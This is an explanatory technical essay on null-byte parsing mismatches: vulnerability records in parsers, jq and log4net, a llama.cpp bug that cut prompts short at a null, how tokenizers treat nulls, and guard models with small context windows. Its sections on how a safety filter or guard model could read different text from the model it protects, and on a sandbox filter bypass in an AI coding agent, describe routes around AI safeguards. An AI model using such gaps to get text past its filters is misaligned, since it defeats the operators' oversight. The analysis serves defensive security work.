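Sassaman and colleagues are sceptical of any monitor that has to repeat the parsing done by the program it protects. They argue that an intrusion detection system, which watches a network for attacks, must interpret traffic exactly as the target machine does, and that a more elaborate model makes this agreement harder to prove. They conclude that adding such a monitor is not a viable way to secure a weak program. This conclusion seems too strong, since a monitor that misses some attacks can still stop others, and they approve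 of rewriting network traffic to remove ambiguities before it reaches its target.

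## A web parser, a JSON tool and a logger in 2026

Many websites run a proxy, a separate program that checks each request before passing it to the application. The proxy and the application both parse the request, an arrangement that Sassaman and colleagues distrust. On 30 October 2026 the CPAN Security Group, which handles flaws in Perl's public module archive, reported a flaw in HTTP::Parser::XS, a Perl module that splits a web request into its parts. The flaw could lead the proxy and the application to read different paths. Its record, CVE-2026-116130, is the newest on CIRCL's list for CWE-626.

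### A path measured after decoding

The module's parser decoded the path first, which turned `%00`, the code for a null in a web address, into a real null byte, and then measured the result with `strlen`. For a harmless path, the lengths would be:

| Stage | Path | Length |
|---|---|---|
| As sent | `/notes%00/archive` | 17 |
| After decoding | "/notes", a null and "/archive" | 15 |
| As measured by `strlen` | "/notes" | 6 |

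A proxy could check the path in either of its longer forms, while the application acted on "/notes". The parser called `strlen` after decoding the path, when it should have used the number of bytes the decoder had written. Before decoding, `strlen` would have returned the correct length, because the escape contains no zero byte.

Whether the proxy still blocks the request depends on its rule. If it blocks every path that begins with "/notes", it blocks the request, because the full path and the shortened one both begin that way. If it blocks only the exact path "/notes", it lets the longer path through, and the application opens the page that the rule should protect.

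XS is Perl's interface to C code, and module authors often use it for speed. The module also has a version of the parser written entirely in Perl, which did not have the flaw. Perl stores the length of every string, so the pure-Perl version treats a decoded null as an ordinary character and keeps all 15 bytes of the path. Two servers running the same application and the same release of the module could therefore route the same request differently if they loaded different versions of the parser.

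Release 0.18 fixed the parser. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, rated the flaw critical, at 9.1 out of 10, based on serious harm to both the integrity and the availability of a system. The availability rating is hard to understand, since there is no crash or outage in the flaw's description. In a separate assessment on the same record, CISA called the technical impact partial and listed no known exploitation.

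### Three records for jq

jq is a command-line tool that extracts and rearranges JSON data according to short programs. A user can keep such a program in a file and load it with the option `-f`. GitHub published CVE-2026-41256 on 11 May 2026, and the record is on GCVE's list for CWE-158, the Common Weakness Enumeration page *Improper Neutralization of Null Byte or NUL Character*. In release 1.8.1 and earlier, jq read the program file only up to the first null and ran that part as if it were the whole program.

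Suppose the file contains `.name`, a null byte and then ` | length`. jq runs `.name`, which prints a person's name, and ignores the nine characters after the null without an error. Someone who reads the whole file therefore sees more than jq runs. A null byte cut instructions short in a similar way in llama.cpp, a program for running language models.

The jq flaw has a medium score of 5.5, partly because a user has to run the file. The record lists no fixed release. It describes the flaw as a remnant of an earlier one, CVE-2026-33948, which the developers had fixed in the code that reads JSON data but not in the code that reads programs.

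GitHub published a third record, CVE-2026-43895, on the same day, with a score of 4.4. A jq program can import other files, and jq accepted import paths that contained a null. It then looked for the file with C functions, which used only the part of the path before the null. A company might use jq to remove sensitive fields from data before publishing it, and a second program to check which files the jq script imports. The second program could approve the full path while jq opened a different file, and the sensitive fields could stay in the published data. As with PHP's file functions, fixing one place where the program reads text did not fix the others.

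### Log records that ended early

Apache published two CVE records for the log4net flaw on 6 October 2026. log4net is a logging library for Microsoft's .NET platform, which stores the length of each string, but the Windows functions that receive its log entries expect null-terminated strings. CVE-2026-105240 covers the debug output mentioned earlier, and CVE-2026-105239 covers the Windows Event Log. In both cases, Windows received the log entry only up to the first null.

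log4net builds each record from a layout, which might consist of a time, a message, the text of an error and some further fields. If a null arrived in the message, the reader of the log got the time and the beginning of the message, but no error text and nothing to indicate that any was missing. A person whose data reached the log could hide the rest of the record this way.

Both records have a score of 5.3, but the Event Log flaw is probably more serious in practice, because administrators keep the Event Log and consult it after an incident, while debug output usually disappears unless a developer is watching. Release 3.5.0 fixed both flaws, which had been present since release 1.2.9. The records list the Apache Software Foundation as the finder and an AI product, Claude Security, as the tool.

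### When the check reads only the beginning

In the parser and the jq import, the component that acted on the text read less than the check. A safety filter that truncates its input would have the opposite problem. Both directions occur among other recent records on the two lists:

| Software | Published | Component that read less | Score | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-M/Agent, a job scheduler's agent | 16 September 2025 | The check | 9.0 | No release named |
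| PhastPress, a WordPress plugin | 23 December 2025 | The code that built the file path | 9.8 | After 3.7 |
| Netty, a network library (domain names) | 13 May 2026 | C libraries that receive the name | 7.5 | 4.1.133 and 4.2.13 |
| Envoy, a network proxy | 26 June 2026 | The check | 4.4 | 1.35.11, 1.36.7, 1.37.3 and 1.38.1 |
| Electron, a framework for desktop programs | 5 August 2026 | The function that opened the file | 6.0 | 39.8.6, 40.9.0, 41.1.1 and a beta of 42 |

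Control-M/Agent, made by BMC, runs scheduled jobs on a company's computers. It can restrict which clients can send it commands by checking the email address in each client's certificate against an access control list. According to the Common Weakness Enumeration page, this check stopped at the first null byte in the address, so a specially made certificate could get past the list. Jean-Romain Garnier of Airbus found the flaw.

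The flaw existed only where the agent used the C router, a component that was the default in releases 9.0.18 to 9.0.20 and remains an option in newer ones. As with the Perl parser, whether a null cut the text short depended on which of two implementations the product used. The record links to BMC's mitigation page.

The Control-M flaw is the closest match to a truncated safety filter, because the check examined only the beginning of a text, but it differs in two ways. An access control list accepts only particular addresses, so the beginning had to match one of them, whereas a safety filter would accept most ordinary text as a beginning. Also, the harm in Control-M came from the access that the check granted, and there is no record of a second program acting on the rest of the address. A language model behind a truncated filter would receive the rest of the message and respond to it.

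Envoy, a newer program written in C++, repeats the 2009 certificate flaw. When it connects to a server, it compares the name in the server's certificate with the one in its own configuration. It first extracted the full name correctly, with its length and any null inside it. It then lost the length by passing the name on in C form, as a bare address in memory, and the comparison function measured it again with `strlen`, which stops at the first null. A name containing a null could therefore match the configured name if the part before the null did. The score is low because the attack is difficult, requiring both high privileges and an unusual certificate.

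The shorter reading can also come from code outside C, as it did in the PhastPress plugin. One function checked the file's extension, and another removed everything after a null before building the path. Because this apparent precaution came after the check, the two functions could work on different names. Removing the text first would have given both functions the same name.

Netty could also shorten a domain name that contained no null. When it prepared a name for a lookup, it stopped at the first empty part between two dots, so it encoded only "a." from "a..b.com" and dropped the rest without an error. According to the advisory, this could undermine a list of permitted domains for the same reason a null could.

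### How many records there are

CIRCL counted 13 records for CWE-626 on 15 November 2026. An earlier copy of the list at GCVE had 11, the newest from August. GCVE's list for CWE-158 grew from 53 to 55 records during October. *Improper Neutralization of Null Byte or NUL Character* on cve.yack.one, which counts only CVE records, had 33 under CWE-158 on 25 October.

The larger totals partly reflect double counting. The Common Weakness Enumeration page lists GitHub's own advisories next to the CVE records they repeat, including those for log4net and Control-M. Some other entries do not belong there. One concerns the compression library LZ4, which mishandled checks for NULL, which in C means an empty memory address rather than a null byte in text. Another concerns a missing security check in the X.Org display server. The CWE-626 list also includes a Linux kernel data leak whose description does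 not mention a null byte.

Some entries involve a null byte but no mismatch. free5GC, software for mobile phone networks, accepted a null byte in a request and put it into a web address, which a library then rejected. The user got a general server error instead of the correct "bad request" reply. GitHub scored this flaw 8.7, almost twice the score of Envoy's faulty identity check, so the scores are a poor guide to how badly a null byte undermined a check.

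Despite the duplicates, these lists probably understate the problem, because MITRE observes that the mismatch seldom gets its own CVE number and because people file the same mistake under different labels. CIRCL's *CVE-2017-7522 (GCVE-0-2017-7522)* describes a certificate with an embedded null that could stop an OpenVPN server, but the record is under CWE-20, the general label for poor input validation. Averlon's *CVE-2026-63385* describes a flaw with almost the same cause as the one in the Perl parser. The C library libevent decoded `%00` into a null, and other C code could then shorten a path that had passed a check. Neither list includes this flaw among its 2026 records.

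The dates on the CWE-626 list also suggest uneven labelling. The list has no CVE records between September 2020 and April 2026, then five in about six months. The flaws in Control-M and PhastPress date from that gap, and both are on the CWE-158 list. Of the 33 CVE records listed on cve.yack.one, 15 date from 2026. Programmers may be making the mistake more often, but the log4net flaws were old when Apache found them with an AI tool, so more thorough searching is at least as likely to explain the increase.

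Flaws that never get a number are missing from every such list. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes one such flaw, a null-byte mismatch in an AI coding agent's network filter that a researcher disclosed in May 2026, after it was fixed.

Even a complete list of flaws would not show how many programs contain them. The record for Netty's domain name flaw has 71 product entries, most for Red Hat software. Some are marked unaffected, but many of the others had the flaw only because they included Netty.

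Null bytes account for a small share of the known cases in which two programs read one input differently. In late November 2026, CIRCL had 766 records for HTTP request smuggling, in which two web servers identify the boundary between requests differently. Researchers have studied request smuggling intensively and have an established name for it, which makes it easier to find and label. The difference in numbers therefore makes null-byte flaws look rarer than they are.

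Attackers have exploited a null-byte flaw in Wing FTP Server, a file-transfer program. Its web interfaces mishandled null bytes in a way that let an attacker run commands on the server. Release 7.4.4 fixed the flaw. The vulnerability record appeared on 10 July 2025 with the maximum severity score of 10, and four days later CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

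## A null byte that cut prompts short in llama.cpp

A bug in llama.cpp, a program for running language models, let a null byte cut a conversation short before it reached the model. The missing part could include the user's question. A null had similarly made jq run only the beginning of a program. The llama.cpp developers fixed their bug in about July 2026.

llama.cpp is free software that people use to run models on their own machines. The version that the Linux distribution Debian packaged in early 2026 has about 354,000 lines of C++ and 51,000 lines of C. It can store a model's numbers in as few as 1.5 bits each, so that a large model needs less memory, and it runs on phones as well as servers. Google keeps a copy of llama.cpp in the source code of Android Studio, its tool for writing Android apps.

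Some models accept images or sound as well as text. llama.cpp at first had separate command-line programs for several of these models. This confused users, so the developers replaced them with a single program built on a library called libmtmd. The library turns an image or a recording into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the model processes along with the text tokens.

A bug in llama.cpp's libmtmd let a null byte in a message cut off the prompt just before the tokenizer, according to *mtmd*, the note on the fix in release b9979. The model did not receive any later messages or the marker that tells it to answer, and the program logged nothing.

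### How the prompt lost its length

llama.cpp's server receives the whole conversation as JSON and uses the chat template to join the messages into one prompt, with markers around each message and one at the end to show that the model's answer comes next. The result is a C++ string, so a null in a message does no harm at this stage.

In the unrepaired version of llama.cpp's *server-common.cpp*, the server next called `prompt.c_str()`, which returns the address of the prompt's first byte, and passed that address to libmtmd in a small data structure. The structure, defined in *mtmd.h*, held the address and two yes-or-no settings for the tokenizer, but had no field for the prompt's length.

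libmtmd then made its own copy of the prompt, with this line from llama.cpp's *mtmd.cpp*:

`input_text = text->text;`

The left side is a C++ string again, but the right side is only an address, so C++ has to search for the end of the text and stops at the first null. The new string's stored length therefore counted only the bytes before the null. The library's later steps split the text wherever an image belongs and pass each piece to the tokenizer with its length. These steps worked correctly, but the prompt was cut short before it reached them.

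The code on both sides of the handover stored string lengths, but the single step between them lost the length, so the prompt was cut off at the null byte. Envoy lost the length of a certificate name in the same way.

libmtmd did ask for the size of everything else. A program has to give it the width and height of an image and the number of samples in a recording. Nobody would try to mark the end of an image with a zero, because a single black pixel is three zero bytes. With text, the address alone was enough for nearly every prompt.

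The missing length probably goes back to change 13184, *mtmd : add C public API*, which gave libmtmd a C interface. Until then, the command-line program had passed the prompt as a C++ string. The change replaced the string with only its address. A C interface lets programs in many languages use a library, but the developer has to pass a string's length as a separate value. A copy of llama.cpp from May 2025 already has the structure without a length, so the bug probably lasted more than a year.

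A better design already existed in llama.cpp's main C interface, which has a tokenizing function that takes both an address and a length. According to libmtmd's header file, contributors should keep the two interfaces aligned. To fix the bug, change 25548 aligned them for the prompt by adding a length field, `text_len`, and passing it through the code that handles the prompt.

When PHP's developers considered passing lengths to their file functions in 2010, they worried about breaking existing add-ons. llama.cpp's developers had more freedom because they had warned in the header file that libmtmd was experimental and its interface would change often. Even so, a program that fills in the structure itself now has to supply the length. An example in llama-cpp-d's *llama.mtmd*, the documentation of a wrapper for the D programming language, passes only the address of the prompt's first character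 and the two settings. D stores the length of every string, so the correct length is available, but the old structure had no field for it. D also does not guarantee a null after the last character, and without one, C code reads past the end of the prompt.

### One conversation before and after the repair

Suppose a user writes "My garden is small", then a null byte, then " and shady." The model replies "How can I help?" and the user asks "Which ferns would suit it?" The three messages contain 71 bytes, not counting the template's markers. This is what libmtmd passed to the tokenizer:

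| Part of the prompt | Bytes | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message, up to the null | 18 | Passed on | Passed on |
| The null | 1 | Lost | Passed on |
| Rest of the first message | 11 | Lost | Passed on |
| The model's reply | 15 | Lost | Passed on |
| The user's question | 26 | Lost | Passed on |
| Marker for the model's answer | Varies | Lost | Passed on |

Before the repair, the model received 18 of the 71 bytes, and the message had no closing marker. Language models continue text, so the model might have finished the user's sentence, or closed the message itself and replied. Either way, it could not have answered the question about ferns.

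Asking again or rephrasing the question would not have helped. Chat programs usually send the whole conversation with every request, so the null in the first message would have cut the prompt at the same place each time, and the model would have received the same 18 bytes.

After the repair, all 71 bytes reach the tokenizer, and its own rules determine what becomes of the null.

The release note's statement that the program logged nothing is true only if no image or recording came after the null, as in any text-only conversation. If the user had attached a photo to the last message, the server would have put a placeholder for it into the prompt, and the cut would have removed that placeholder. libmtmd, which compares the number of placeholders with the number of images, would then have counted one image and no placeholders, logged an error and rejected the prompt.

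Debug output would not have helped much either. libmtmd could print each piece of text before tokenizing it, but by then the text had already been cut short, and nothing in the output showed this. The server's code also had a line meant to print the whole prompt, but the developers had disabled it because the output could be very long. Even if enabled, it would have stopped at the null byte because it printed the prompt as a C string.

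### Why text-only models received the whole prompt

A server running a text-only model passed the prompt as a C++ string to llama.cpp's general tokenizing code instead of using libmtmd. That code gave the tokenizer the string's address and full length, so a null byte counted like any other byte and did not cut the prompt short.

Which path a chat request took depended on the model the operator had loaded. In llama.cpp's *server-context.cpp*, also from before the repair, the server checks whether the model's image or audio component is present. If it was, every chat request went through libmtmd, even one without an image. (The server also has its own request format, in which a program sends a finished prompt instead of a list of messages. Those requests used libmtmd only if they came with an image or a recording.)

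An operator could therefore have tested a text-only model with a null byte, found nothing wrong, and then introduced the bug by switching to a model that accepts images, without changing the program or the messages. The two versions of the Perl web parser created a similar problem.

### The 2023 change to model files

llama.cpp's developers had dealt with null-terminated strings once before, in the files that store models. GGML's *GGUF* specifies the format of these files, which contain all the information a program needs to load a model. GGML is the library that does llama.cpp's calculations. Developers usually build a model with PyTorch, a Python framework, or something similar, and then convert it to GGUF. A GGUF file therefore often carries text from Python, which stores the length of a string, to a program written in C or C++, much as a CGI script passed file names from Perl to the operating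 system.

Around the end of August 2023, Georgi Gerganov (ggerganov), who started llama.cpp, removed the null terminator from strings in GGUF files in *gguf : fix strings to not be null-terminated*. A string in a GGUF file now consists of its length followed by that many bytes. A neighbouring change, *gguf : add 64-bit support (GGUF v2)* (ggerganov, 2023), enlarged the format's length fields to 64 bits.

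The change determined how the file stores text, but a program that reads the file can still add a null terminator. A University of Freiburg course page on parsing GGUF files in C reminds students that the strings have no terminating null and that they must add one before printing them. This works for ordinary names, but if a name contained a null, the program would load all of it and print only the part before the null.

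The 2023 change also did not stop the developers from relying on a terminator in libmtmd less than two years later. One likely reason is that a file format has a written specification because strangers write programs for it, whereas llama.cpp's server passed prompts to libmtmd within a single project. A few developers could change both sides, so nobody had to write down whether a prompt may contain a null byte.

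### What the bug meant for a filter in front of the model

A filter normally gets its copy of the conversation before llama.cpp's server builds the prompt, so it would have read all 71 bytes of the example, while the model received 18. This is the reverse of the case where the filter's copy is cut short.

This makes the bug much less dangerous than one that cut short the filter's input. The filter had received every word that reached the model, so nobody could have used the null byte to send the model uninspected text. If a word list allowed the full prompt, it would also have allowed the shortened one.

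A classifier's decision to allow a prompt might have been wrong for the shortened version, because losing the text after the null byte can change the meaning of the rest. For example, suppose a gardening service uses a filter to block medical questions, and a user sends "How do I remove a mole from my lawn?" with a null byte right after "mole". The filter reads the full question and correctly allows it. The model receives only "How do I remove a mole" and may answer it as a question about skin, which is the kind of question the service meant to block.

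The cut could also remove an operator's instructions. These normally come at the start of a prompt and would have survived unless they contained the null themselves. But some operators repeat a rule after the user's message, and the model would not have received that reminder. The model's behaviour would also have been harder to predict without the answer marker, because developers train chat models on conversations that contain these markers. A guardrail that checks the answer against the conversation would have had trouble too, since it would have compared the answer with a question the model never received.

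The bug probably affected reliability more than safety. A null byte can get into a prompt by accident, for example when an application inserts text from a damaged document. If the user's question came after the document, the model would have received part of the document but not the question, and the user would have got a confusing answer with no explanation.

If the filter itself had run on the affected code, it could have read less than the main model instead of more. Operators can run a guard model in llama.cpp, and one that accepted images would have received its prompt through libmtmd. It would then have judged a shortened conversation, while the main model might have received all of it. But the cut would also have removed the marker that prompts the guard model for its verdict, so it might well have returned something other than a clear "allow". There is no known report of this.

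### What the public record contains

Searches found no vulnerability record for the null-byte bug in llama.cpp, but OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, lists other llama.cpp flaws. *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) describes one in the tokenizer, which mixed signed and unsigned numbers when it compared sizes. A manipulated text could make it write past the end of its memory. The flaw's severity is 8.6 out of 10, and release b5721 fixed it.

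OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* describes a miscalculated size in the code that reads GGUF files. A malicious file could make llama.cpp calculate a few megabytes for data that needed exabytes, which might let an attacker run code. Passing a length prevents early truncation, but a wrong length can make the program write outside its memory, which is usually worse than reading too little of a prompt. In OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), the newest of the three, an internal check in the GGUF reader can fail and stop the program.

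These flaws corrupt memory or cause a crash, and severity scores measure both effects well. The null-byte bug did neither, and the developers described its repair as an ordinary fix. That may be why it has no record, although the searches could have missed one.

General web searches in late 2026 found no published case of a null byte cutting short the text that a moderation classifier read in production. One may exist, because those searches did not systematically cover security advisories, vulnerability databases or statements from filter providers. The closest documented cases are the llama.cpp bug, where the model received the shortened text, and the null-byte mismatch in an AI coding agent's network filter, which controls connections and does not judge what people write.

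Unpublished cases are even harder to rule out. The llama.cpp bug is public because anyone can read the project's code and release notes. A company that offers a moderation filter as a closed service could find and fix the same mistake without disclosing it.

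## How tokenizers treat a null byte

After llama.cpp's developers fixed their program, a null byte in a prompt reached the tokenizer along with everything after it. Tokenizers handle unusual characters differently, and a guard model often uses a different tokenizer from the model it protects, so the two can receive the same bytes and still process different text. Some common tokenizers delete a null byte and others keep it, but their documented rules do not discard the text after it.

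### From text to numbers

*UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) defines tokenization as cutting a string into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. One character can take up several bytes, and a tokenizer that works on bytes can split it across two tokens.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, publishes a library of tokenizers that many developers use. Its documentation, docs.rs' *Crate tokenizers*, divides the work into steps. For the sentence "The cat is now here in the garden." they could go like this:

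1. The normaliser rewrites the text into a standard form. If it changes capitals to small letters, the sentence now begins with "the".
2. The pre-tokeniser splits the text. One version in Hugging Face's *Pre-tokenizers* splits at spaces and makes each punctuation mark a separate piece, which gives eight words and a full stop.
3. An algorithm looks up each piece in the vocabulary. A common word usually has its own token, while a rare word may need several. Each token has a number, so the output is a list of numbers.

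The language model uses each number to look up a row of learned values, called an embedding, in a table. Its calculations start from these values, not from the letters.

The normalizer may remove a null byte, the pre-tokenizer may split a word at it, and the vocabulary may lack a token for it.

### The BERT normaliser

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers use it to analyse text rather than to write it, and many text classifiers descend from it. Hugging Face's version of its normaliser, whose source code is in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*, deletes every character that meets this condition:

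`c as usize == 0 || c as usize == 0xfffd || is_control(c)`

Here `c` is a character, `||` means "or", and the zero is the null. `0xfffd` is the replacement character, which software inserts where it could not decode some bytes. The last part tests for control characters, which the library defines broadly to include invisible formatting characters, private-use characters and code points that Unicode has not assigned. The separate test for the null is redundant because the null is a control character, but the replacement character needs its own test because Unicode classes it as a symbol.

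Tabs, newlines and carriage returns are exceptions, and the normaliser turns each into a space. It then puts spaces around Chinese characters, removes accents and lowercases the text. The cleaning step that deletes the null is on by default, but a developer can switch it off with the `clean_text` setting.

A Java version, documented in Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer*, also removes control characters before the lookup. The documentation warns against skipping the cleaning. Without it, any word that is not in the vocabulary in exactly that form would become the same "unknown" token. For a BERT model trained on lowercase text, this would include every capitalised word. A word containing a null would probably become an unknown token too, but the tokenizer would continue with the next word.

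The broad definition of a control character also affects ordinary text. Persian spelling uses an invisible formatting character, the zero-width non-joiner, between some parts of words, and the BERT normaliser deletes it. It also deletes the joiners that combine several emoji into one picture. A classifier with this normaliser therefore often reads something slightly different from the delivered text, even when that text contains no null.

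Hugging Face's library records the original position of each remaining character, so a developer can trace a flagged word back to its place in the message. OpenNLP's class does not offer this.

### A token for every byte

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GlitchPatch* as an ordered set of merge rules learned from a large body of text. The tokenizer starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs, in the order of the rules, until no rule applies. In byte-level BPE, the smallest units are the 256 possible bytes. Seven of the ten models in the *GlitchPatch* experiments use byte-level BPE, including the Llama and Qwen models.

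Hugging Face's *Normalizers* describes how the library gives every byte value its own visible character, following a table from OpenAI's GPT-2, so that the tokenizer can process any input without using an unknown token. A newline, for instance, becomes "Ċ". The tokenizer reverses this replacement when it turns tokens back into text.

According to docs.rs' *splintr 0.9.1*, the documentation of another tokenizer library, 188 of the bytes stand for themselves. The other 68, including bytes 0 to 32, get characters from U+0100 onwards. The null byte is first in this group, so it becomes U+0100, the letter "Ā". A real "Ā" in Latvian or Māori text can't be confused with a null, because UTF-8 encodes it as two bytes, which become "Ä" and "Ģ".

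In GPT-2's vocabulary, the 188 bytes that stand for themselves take numbers 0 to 187, so the null byte is token 188. This fits Rumbelow and Watkins's *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, which lists the control characters with values 1 and 2 as tokens 189 and 190.

Merge rules come from pairs that occur often, and nulls are rare in ordinary text, so a null usually stays a separate token. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer also separates letters from other symbols, so a null in the middle of a word splits the word in two.

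### SentencePiece and byte fallback

SentencePiece is a tokenizer library from Google that learns its vocabulary directly from raw text. According to Tang and colleagues, Google's Gemma models and an older Mistral model use it. How SentencePiece handles a null byte depends on the normalisation rule and whether byte fallback is on, both of which the model's developers choose when they train the tokenizer.

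SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* lists the normalisation rules developers can choose. The default, `nmt_nfkc`, is a variant of NFKC, one of Unicode's standard forms, with extra rules for spaces. NFKC replaces characters with more basic equivalents, such as the single character "ﬁ" with the letters "f" and "i". Developers can also choose plain NFKC, versions of both that remove most differences between capital and small letters, or `identity`, which changes nothing. Or they can write their own table of replacements, where an empty replacement deletes the character. SentencePiece saves the rule in the model file, so every program that loads the file with the library applies it. But with the BERT normaliser, a setting in the program can switch the cleaning off.

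Unicode's normalization forms, such as NFKC, do not remove control characters, so a developer's statement that a tokenizer "applies NFKC" is no reason to think it deletes nulls.

Documentation can also be wrong. Hugging Face's library includes a normaliser called Nmt, which its documentation describes as equivalent to SentencePiece's original preprocessing for translation. The documentation's example turns "Hello", a null and "World" into "Hello World", apparently replacing the null with a space. But the source code in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.23.1* deletes control characters only from value 1 upwards and has no rule for value 0, so the null stays in the text and reaches the tokenizer. The documentation belongs to a test version of release 0.23.0, so the code could have changed in between, but a mistake in the example is more likely.

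The normalisers treat three unusual characters as follows:

| Step | Null | Replacement character | Tab |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT normaliser, default settings | Deleted | Deleted | Becomes a space |
| Nmt normaliser, according to its source code | Kept | Becomes a space | Becomes a space |
| NFKC alone | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Byte-level encoding alone | Kept | Kept | Kept |

If a character survives normalisation but has no token in the vocabulary, SentencePiece uses the unknown token unless byte fallback is on. With byte fallback, it splits the character into its UTF-8 bytes and uses one token for each, from a set of 256 reserved in the vocabulary. A null is a single byte, so it becomes a single token. A reply in the forum thread *How using parameter byte_fallback with opennmt-tokenizer* points out that nobody can turn the option on for a tokenizer trained without it.

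Byte-level BPE builds all text from bytes, whereas byte fallback uses bytes only for characters missing from the vocabulary. The two methods usually give the same result for a null that reaches the vocabulary lookup. A tokenizer with neither method still processes the rest of the text, but the model can't distinguish the null from any other unknown character.

### A null as padding

*Back to Bytes* (Moryossef, Meister and colleagues, 2025) gives the null a special function. Its UTF8Tokenizer uses the byte values, from 0 to 255, as token numbers. This leaves no numbers for special tokens, so control characters mark, for example, the beginning and end of a message.

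The null serves as padding, as it once did on teleprinters. Software often runs several texts through a model at once. The texts must all be the same length, so the software fills out the shorter ones with a padding token that the model ignores.

The design assumes that no null occurs inside a text. Moryossef and colleagues acknowledge that a control character that already has a meaning could conflict with their markers, and they advise developers to escape such characters before tokenization. If an unescaped null got into a message, a model that ignores every token 0 would skip it and process the rest of the text. But a program that finds the end of the text by looking for the first padding token would stop at the null, as C does.

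### One sentence, three readers

If a null replaces the space between "now" and "here" in the sentence about the cat, the sentence still has 34 characters: 14 before the null, the null itself and 19 after it.

| What the reader does with the null | Text it reads | Characters read after the null |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it, like the BERT normaliser | "the cat is nowhere in the garden." | 19 of 19 |
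| Keeps it, like byte-level BPE | "The cat is now", the null and "here in the garden." | 19 of 19 |
| Stops at it, like a C function | "The cat is now" | None |

The BERT normaliser changed the meaning of the sentence by deleting the null, which joined "now" and "here" into "nowhere". A classifier behind it receives a sentence saying that the cat is missing, while a language model that keeps the null may well process the sentence as saying that the cat is in the garden. The two inputs differ in form, but the classifier still receives all the text after the null. Turning nulls into spaces would avoid this particular error, but it would split any word that had a null in the middle.

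A classifier that stops at the null never reads the text after it, s in the earlier notation, so s cannot affect its verdict. If the classifier instead deletes the null, it reads F(x) = ps, and s can still change the verdict.

If the classifier deletes nulls, it gives a message the same verdict with or without a null. The operator then only needs to know whether the language model responds to both versions in the same way. If it does, the verdict is as reliable as it would be without the null.

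Differences in form are also easier to measure than cuts. Developers normally train and test a classifier on text that has gone through its normaliser, so its published accuracy already includes the effect of lowercasing and removing accents. Their test texts probably contain few nulls, but they can add some. Testing the classifier alone cannot reveal whether another program cuts the text before it reaches the classifier.

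The BERT normaliser therefore does not explain why a filter would miss the end of a message. Something else must have cut the text short, such as a limit on input length or code that passes the text on as a null-terminated string, as in the llama.cpp bug.

The order of the components also matters. If the normaliser deletes the null first, a C function can read all 33 remaining characters. If the C function comes first, the normaliser receives only "The cat is now" and has no null to delete. An operator therefore cannot tell from the normaliser's source code alone whether the filter gets the whole message.

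### What a model has learned about the null

A tokenizer may have a token for the null byte even though null bytes hardly ever appeared in the model's training data. Developers often create the vocabulary separately from that data, so some tokens rarely or never occur in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for such tokens by comparing the values that models stored for each token, because untrained tokens tend to keep similar values.

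In GPT-2, the null appeared untrained, as did every other character with a value from 0 to 31 except the newline. The 13 byte values that UTF-8 never uses also appeared untrained, but they matter less because, unlike the null, they cannot occur in valid text. Land and Bartolo consider it reasonable for a tokenizer to remove or replace many control characters, but GPT-2's tokenizer does not do this, so it passes the null to a model that probably learned nothing about it.

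Rumbelow and Watkins saw signs of this in January 2023, when they measured how far each token's embedding was from the average of all embeddings. Control characters make up 12 of the 21 tokens they list as closest to the average in the smallest GPT-2 model, and 13 of the 20 they list as farthest from it in the largest. They suggested that the embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in training stay near their random starting values, and that different starting values could explain why the two models differ. The null byte is in neither list.

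They also asked the models to repeat 85 odd tokens after showing them three examples of correct repetition. The smallest GPT-2 model repeated 18 correctly, and the largest repeated 43. With 100 ordinary words, the scores were 82 and 98. Untrained tokens can thus make a model fail at a very simple task. But the scores combine control characters with the other odd tokens, most of which are fragments of user names and web code.

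The comments below their article give a reason not to read too much into such responses. A commenter gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, described them as a possible coded language and asked for a sentence in it with an English translation. GPT-3 produced 17 control characters and translated them as an announcement that it was time to activate the plan. Another reader suggested a comparison, so the commenter sent a similar prompt without the list. GPT-3 replied that it was a sentient being striving to fulfil its purpose. The wording of the prompt was probably enough to produce the dramatic answers.

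Newer models still have odd tokens. Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of their ten models and counted it as a glitch token if the model could not repeat it, spell it or give its length. In Qwen3.8-27B, 29,451 of 248,320 tokens (about 12 per cent) failed at least one test. This rate is a little misleading, because about a fifth of these tokens failed only the length test, and language models often miscount letters.

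It also shows little about the null byte, because the 256 single-byte tokens make up about 0.1 per cent of that vocabulary. All of them could fail without visibly changing the total. Tang and colleagues do not report a separate result for the null byte.

Their repair, GlitchPatch, probably could not help with a null byte either. It replaces a glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that stand for the same bytes. For example, a model asked about the glitch token "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but with "fort awesome" it correctly described an icon library. A null is a single byte, so byte-level BPE has no smaller tokens that could replace it.

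A model may still understand a word that a null has split, since Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models coped well with text divided into unusual tokens. But those models received only the text's own tokens, without an extra one in the middle, and the icon library example shows that one added character can change an answer completely.

A simple, direct test would be to give a model a few thousand harmless questions, once as written and once with a null at a random place, and compare the answers. None of these works includes such a test. The results would probably differ between models, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the training data of newer models may contain many more nulls, for instance from computer code and badly converted documents. An operator would therefore have to test the model in use.

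## Guard models that read only part of a long prompt

A filter can miss the end of a long message even without a null byte, because a guard model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. This limit, called the context window, is often far smaller for the guard than for the model it protects. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that a model compares every token with every other token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Its example of a large window is OpenAI's GPT-5, which accepts 272,000 tokens of input.

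Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a small guard model of the same name that labels a text "malicious" if it tries to override the instructions of the developer or user, and "benign" otherwise. The model comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Its window holds 512 tokens, or a little under 400 English words, while GPT-5 accepts inputs up to 531 times as long.

Guard models are small so that they can check every message without a noticeable delay. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* reports that, on a data-centre graphics chip, the larger version takes 92.4 milliseconds to check a full window and the smaller takes 19.3.

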